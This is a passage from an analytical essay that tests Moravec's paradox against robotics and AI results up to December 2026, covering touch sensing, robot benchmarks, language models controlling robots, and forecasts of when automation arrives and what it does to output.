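Brooks puts more weight on touch. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The difference shows how much touch helps, but she still lights the match. She had also learned the skill with normal fingers, so the videos don't show whether someone could learn it without touch.

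Brooks's main argument is that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data. Speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs all succeeded by learning from large amounts of data, but engineers first put that data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, use methods from telephone engineering, which had established what a listener needs to hear. People had long known how to store and transmit sounds, pictures and words intelligibly, but nobody knows how to do this for touch. Brooks shows that engineers prepared the data for the earlier successes, but not that those systems would have failed without this preparation.

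Developers at Figure and Tesla are betting that Brooks is wrong. Figure argues that a humanoid robot sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. The success of LLMs gives these developers some support, since Brooks admits that nearly everyone had expected language to require experience of the world. GEN-1 is better evidence, because it learned to pack phones into cases from recordings of movement and images, with about an hour of robot data.

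Teleoperation is a more direct test, since it puts a human brain in charge of a robot's body. Teleoperators are slow too, which Generalist blames on delays, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback, so some of a robot's clumsiness comes from the machine rather than its algorithms. But people wearing Generalist's pincers can do a huge variety of activities, so a crude gripper doesn't prevent skilled work. Unlike teleoperators, they can feel resistance through the device, which suggests that missing sensation matters more than the shape of the fingers.

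If robots are held back by a poor sense of touch, they should master physical tasks in order of how little touch each requires, regardless of how long ago the skills evolved. Holson observes that towels suit today's robots because a robot only has to pinch and release, can see whether it has a grip, and can be off by a centimetre or more. Robots should take much longer to learn to tighten a bolt by feel. Moravec could accept this explanation, since evolution produced hands as well as brains. It would be a bigger problem for Erdil's argument, which is about how the brain learns.

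### Whether there is a pattern to explain

Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
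| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, deciphering lost scripts |

AI researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, which programmers solve every day, or in tasks on which neither makes progress. They are interested in tasks where the two differ, such as soccer, which is easier for people, and web search, which is easier for machines. Suppose each of these four groups contains 100 tasks, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers notice all the tasks in the two groups that interest them but only ten in each of the others, they will see a correlation of −0.82 between the two kinds of difficulty.

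This could explain why people believe in a general law, but not why robots handle objects poorly. Researchers have not neglected that problem. Brooks traces work on it back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks.

Narayanan's counterexample is computer vision, which people cited in support of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, but the advance also required using graphics chips to train the networks. A similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, so Narayanan thinks the paradox wrongly reassures people that progress there will be slow. The vision example is a good reason not to assume that skills that evolved long ago will stay hard for machines. But Moravec had blamed poor machine vision on a lack of computing power, and the advance came when researchers found a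 way to use more of it. Newman also still considers it an unsolved problem to work out where to grasp an object in a cluttered scene.

Narayanan thinks the difference between closed and open domains matters more than whether a job is physical. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which ones it won, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Mathematics, where AI made major advances in 2026, is closer to chess because software can check a formal proof. On this view physical work divides the same way, with welding in the closed group and housework in the open one. Robots have worked for sixty years in factories, where engineers control the surroundings, but Newman finds that general-purpose robots are still mostly confined to test facilities and demo videos.

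Narayanan also considers capability forecasts unnecessary, because new technology spreads slowly enough for people to react. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Governments could have used that time to plan for drivers who would lose their jobs. But such planning depends on a forecast that the cars would eventually work, which Narayanan says there was little reason to doubt. Someone choosing between plumbing and programming as a career also needs to forecast which will change first.

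The selection argument is strongest against the popular version of the paradox, in which anything easy for people is hard for AI. Erdil's version predicts difficulty from a skill's evolutionary history and the available data, and one could assess both for any task, even a dull one. The missing groups of tasks also matter less for predicting which jobs AI will automate. Computers already do the tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and where people perform badly, as in predicting stock prices, a machine only has to match them.

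But Erdil has not tested his theory on a random sample either, and AI researchers already found his examples, such as chess, language and plumbing, interesting. The variance test also reintroduces human difficulty, because the gap it measures is what Erdil thinks makes a task seem hard. In his favour, he published his predicted order of automation in 2024, so he could not have chosen the cases to fit later events.

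## The record since 2024 and what it says about timelines

Erdil's predicted order has held so far. By December 2026, two years after he published it, AI had helped prove the most famous conjecture in number theory, while the best system in one test of real robots finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks. But AI may be able to do a task long before it takes over the job, so what AI can do should be scored separately from the work it has taken over.

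| Erdil's prediction | What AI can do by December 2026 | Automation in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and research: early | Prove the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician | Speeds up research at AI companies |
| Software engineering: early | Write programs that steer a humanoid robot | In daily use, but users disagree about how much it helps |
| Digital art: early | Make 3D models of houses and video game worlds | Unclear |
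| Senior management: AI assists, people keep the posts | Unclear | People keep the posts |
| Teaching: not in the late group | Explain most school subjects | Teachers still run classrooms |
| Car repair, plumbing, surgery: late | Sort car parts with 96% success | Proof of concept in factories |

### The early list

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

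Erdil had expected research to be automated early even though data for it is scarce. The scarcity matters less in mathematics, because a model can generate its own attempts and check them with a proof checker. But Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains also implies early success in mathematics, so we can't use that success to judge which of them is right.

AI research is a better test of practice. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI is already speeding up this research dramatically, and cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. Much of this research is programming, so the evidence is also relevant to software. A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that he saw no such speedup. Patel conceded part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*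 (2026). He thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

The evidence on art is mostly demonstrations. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI showed 3D models of a house and a video game world made by its GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI employee also gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. Erdil's early list covers only art that needs no sensorimotor skill, so it leaves out painting. Neither demonstration shows how much paid work artists have lost.

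The prediction about management is almost impossible to refute. Erdil expected people to keep these jobs, so the fact that they still have them confirms his forecast, but they would also have them if AI were useless at management.

Teaching could be a more informative test, because it separates Erdil's rule from the simpler rule that AI takes over screen work first. Teachers and plumbers both work in person, but only plumbers need much dexterity. If Erdil is right, AI should take over a good deal of teaching while plumbers' jobs are still safe. If physical presence is what protects a job, both jobs should be safe. Current models can easily explain fractions, but they don't yet keep thirty children working on them. The question will stay open until AI does that part of the job or schools decide they can manage without it.

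Erdil deserves only modest credit for predicting the overall order. In December 2024, chatbots could already write useful code and robots were already behind, so a forecaster who didn't know about Moravec's paradox could have produced a similar list by extending the trend.

### Robots in factories and laboratories

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable model of this type. Williams traces the design to 2023, when Google researchers took an LLM that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version of that first model could issue only one to three commands a second.

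DeepMind tested the new model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the job. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time and describes the project as a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line.

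Without those details it is hard to say what 96% is worth to a factory. Suppose that it applied to each action and that failures were independent. The chance of completing ten actions in a row would be:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

One run in three would therefore go wrong. To get through ten actions 90% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99% per action, and even then it would complete a job of 100 actions only 37% of the time. (If the 96% already refers to a full container, the rate for each bracket must be higher.) These calculations assume that failures are independent, which real ones aren't. A robot that notices it has dropped a bracket can pick it up again, but it may fail on an awkward part every time. Still, repairing a sink takes a long series of actions, and the plumber may not discover a bad joint until the water is back on.

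Results in the laboratory were less even. DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and speed rose by 20% to 30%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan.

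The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Both tasks use the same hand and bulb, but screwing the bulb in also requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel. We would expect this gap if touch were the main obstacle.

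Other evidence seems to weaken Brooks's argument about touch. Benjie Holson, who set the fifteen challenges for humanoids that Brooks cites, had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots beat the test within months, and the company Physical Intelligence did these tasks using cameras alone, as Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But a person first had to steer the robot through each task hundreds of times, which is far more guidance than an eight-year-old needs.

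### Language models at the controls

In autumn 2026, general-purpose LLMs began to outperform models built for robots. Anthropic had earlier found that LLMs mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a pre-trained controller. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to. Williams reports that it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models.

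Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested the newer models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. A run succeeded only if the model finished the whole task. In the coffee task, for example, at least 150 ml of water had to go through the filter with no more than 5% spilled.

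GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

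The results partly follow Moravec's order, since sums and melodies went well and housework went badly. But Astra perfectly fitted a part onto a cart, which takes precision and no clever reasoning. The failures may have more to do with the objects, since a shirt, unlike a rigid part, changes shape when a hand closes on it.

Real robots have improved at soft objects too. The company XDOF has LLMs control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No AI had done either in this test before, and all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

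Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one index. It measures progress by the odds that the leading system outscores π0, the best robot model of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026, and reached roughly 100 to 1. LLMs now hold the top two places, while dedicated robot models have kept improving at the slower rate.

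LLMs beat an old model by a wide margin, but the best one still finishes only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one of these benchmarks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. The five-week doubling time also rests on very few data points, because two releases within eight days produced most of the recent jump in the index.

### Moravec's three claims after two years

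The order in (a), with reasoning first and perception and movement later, has held up well in closed domains. A machine that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis still can't reliably load a dishwasher. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the usual illustration of a chess robot that can easily choose a move but has trouble making it. Artificial Analysis tested almost exactly this task, in which a simulated robot has to find a checkmate in one move and then move the piece by hand. Astra did not get it right every time.

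The order is less certain in open domains. If Patel is right that current models can't do most white-collar jobs, then AI is still below human level in much ordinary reasoning, as well as in movement. Robots could still learn to do housework before AI can replace a lawyer.

The cause in (b), that older skills embody more evolutionary optimization and so need more computation, has less support. Playground believes that the recent jump came from AI companies training their models specifically to control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots far better than its scores in coding and general intelligence would predict. If Playground is right, three months of this training improved robot control more than the whole year before, which suggests that a lack of suitable training had held robots back more than a lack of what evolution produced over a billion years. Erdil could fairly answer that his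 theory always allowed a learner with worse algorithms to catch up by using more data, but then neither slow nor fast progress in robotics would count strongly against the theory.

One piece of evidence for Moravec's view is that Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, much as the Stanford Cart stopped after each metre. Seeing and moving in real time evidently still take a general-purpose model a lot of computation. But smaller models built for robots react faster, so the delay may be due to the size of the LLM rather than the difficulty of the task.

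The dependence in (c) is the hardest to defend, because LLMs reason without bodies. A defender could reply that LLMs have a sensorimotor foundation indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the training text, and it is full of what they know about weight, distance, heat and things that break.

The reply may well be true, and it would explain why Gemini could improve on Gurevich and Blass's animal puzzle without direct experience of animals. But if a machine can get the foundation from reading, engineers don't have to build a capable robot before a capable reasoner, and that requirement was the part of (c) that mattered to them. Researchers could test the reply by training a model only on formal proofs and seeing how well it reasoned.

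Across 21 LLMs in Playground's data, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This is partly because the models control the robots by writing code. Still, abstract reasoning seems to be a route to sensorimotor skill here, whereas Moravec thought that reasoning rests on that skill.

### Dates

Erdil debated the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) published on 27 November. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

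Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The speed is the most ambitious part of the forecast, given how slowly LLMs control robots today. Success would still be consistent with his predicted order, because folding laundry needs far less dexterity than plumbing or surgery.

Patel's own view changed much more in 2026. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to follow and to produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of progress in domains where a computer can verify the answer, which do not include robotic tasks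 such as folding shirts.

AI's current weaknesses are a poor guide to what it will be able to do later, as Erdil himself argued in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He cited Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computers could take over only work for which programmers could plan every contingency, and were proved wrong by generative AI. Expecting robots to stay clumsy because they are clumsy in 2026 could be the same mistake.

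How much the date for robots matters depends on how far the economy can grow without them. Suppose that physical tasks take up 40% of all working time, that every product needs physical and other work in fixed proportions, and that AI makes the other 60% s times faster. If workers can move freely between the two kinds of work, output rises by a factor of:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/s)

With AI ten times as fast as people, output rises about 2.2-fold. Even if AI did its share instantly, everyone would then be doing physical work and output would rise only 2.5-fold. If robots also doubled the speed of physical work, the limit would be fivefold. The assumption of fixed proportions is strict, since people could buy more software if it were cheap and plumbing were expensive. But houses still need pipes, and as long as such needs remain, slow robots would limit output even in an economy with brilliant AI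 researchers.

Those researchers might also improve robots. Williams expects roboticists to use models like Astra to create simulations and training data, which might speed up robotics significantly even if LLMs never control robots directly. Gasgoo reports that Google has started using its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse why robots failed. Patel's forecast of experts in every field by 2030 presumably includes robotics.

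Physical experiments limit how far this can go. XDOF's six robot stations can run 480 trials in a day. A cleverer researcher would choose better trials but would still have to wait for the arms to move. Simulation avoids the wait, but it is less reliable for handling objects than for walking. A company can run more trials by buying more robots, but those robots have to be built first.

Playground makes two projections. If progress continues at the pace set since September, within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the pace of the previous two years, it will finish about a quarter of them. Even in the faster projection, cost remains a problem, because $12 for three minutes is $240 an hour, more than most plumbers charge. *Robot-Use Agents* expects developers to overcome the delays and unreliability of LLM control.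 Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student whom Williams interviewed, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.
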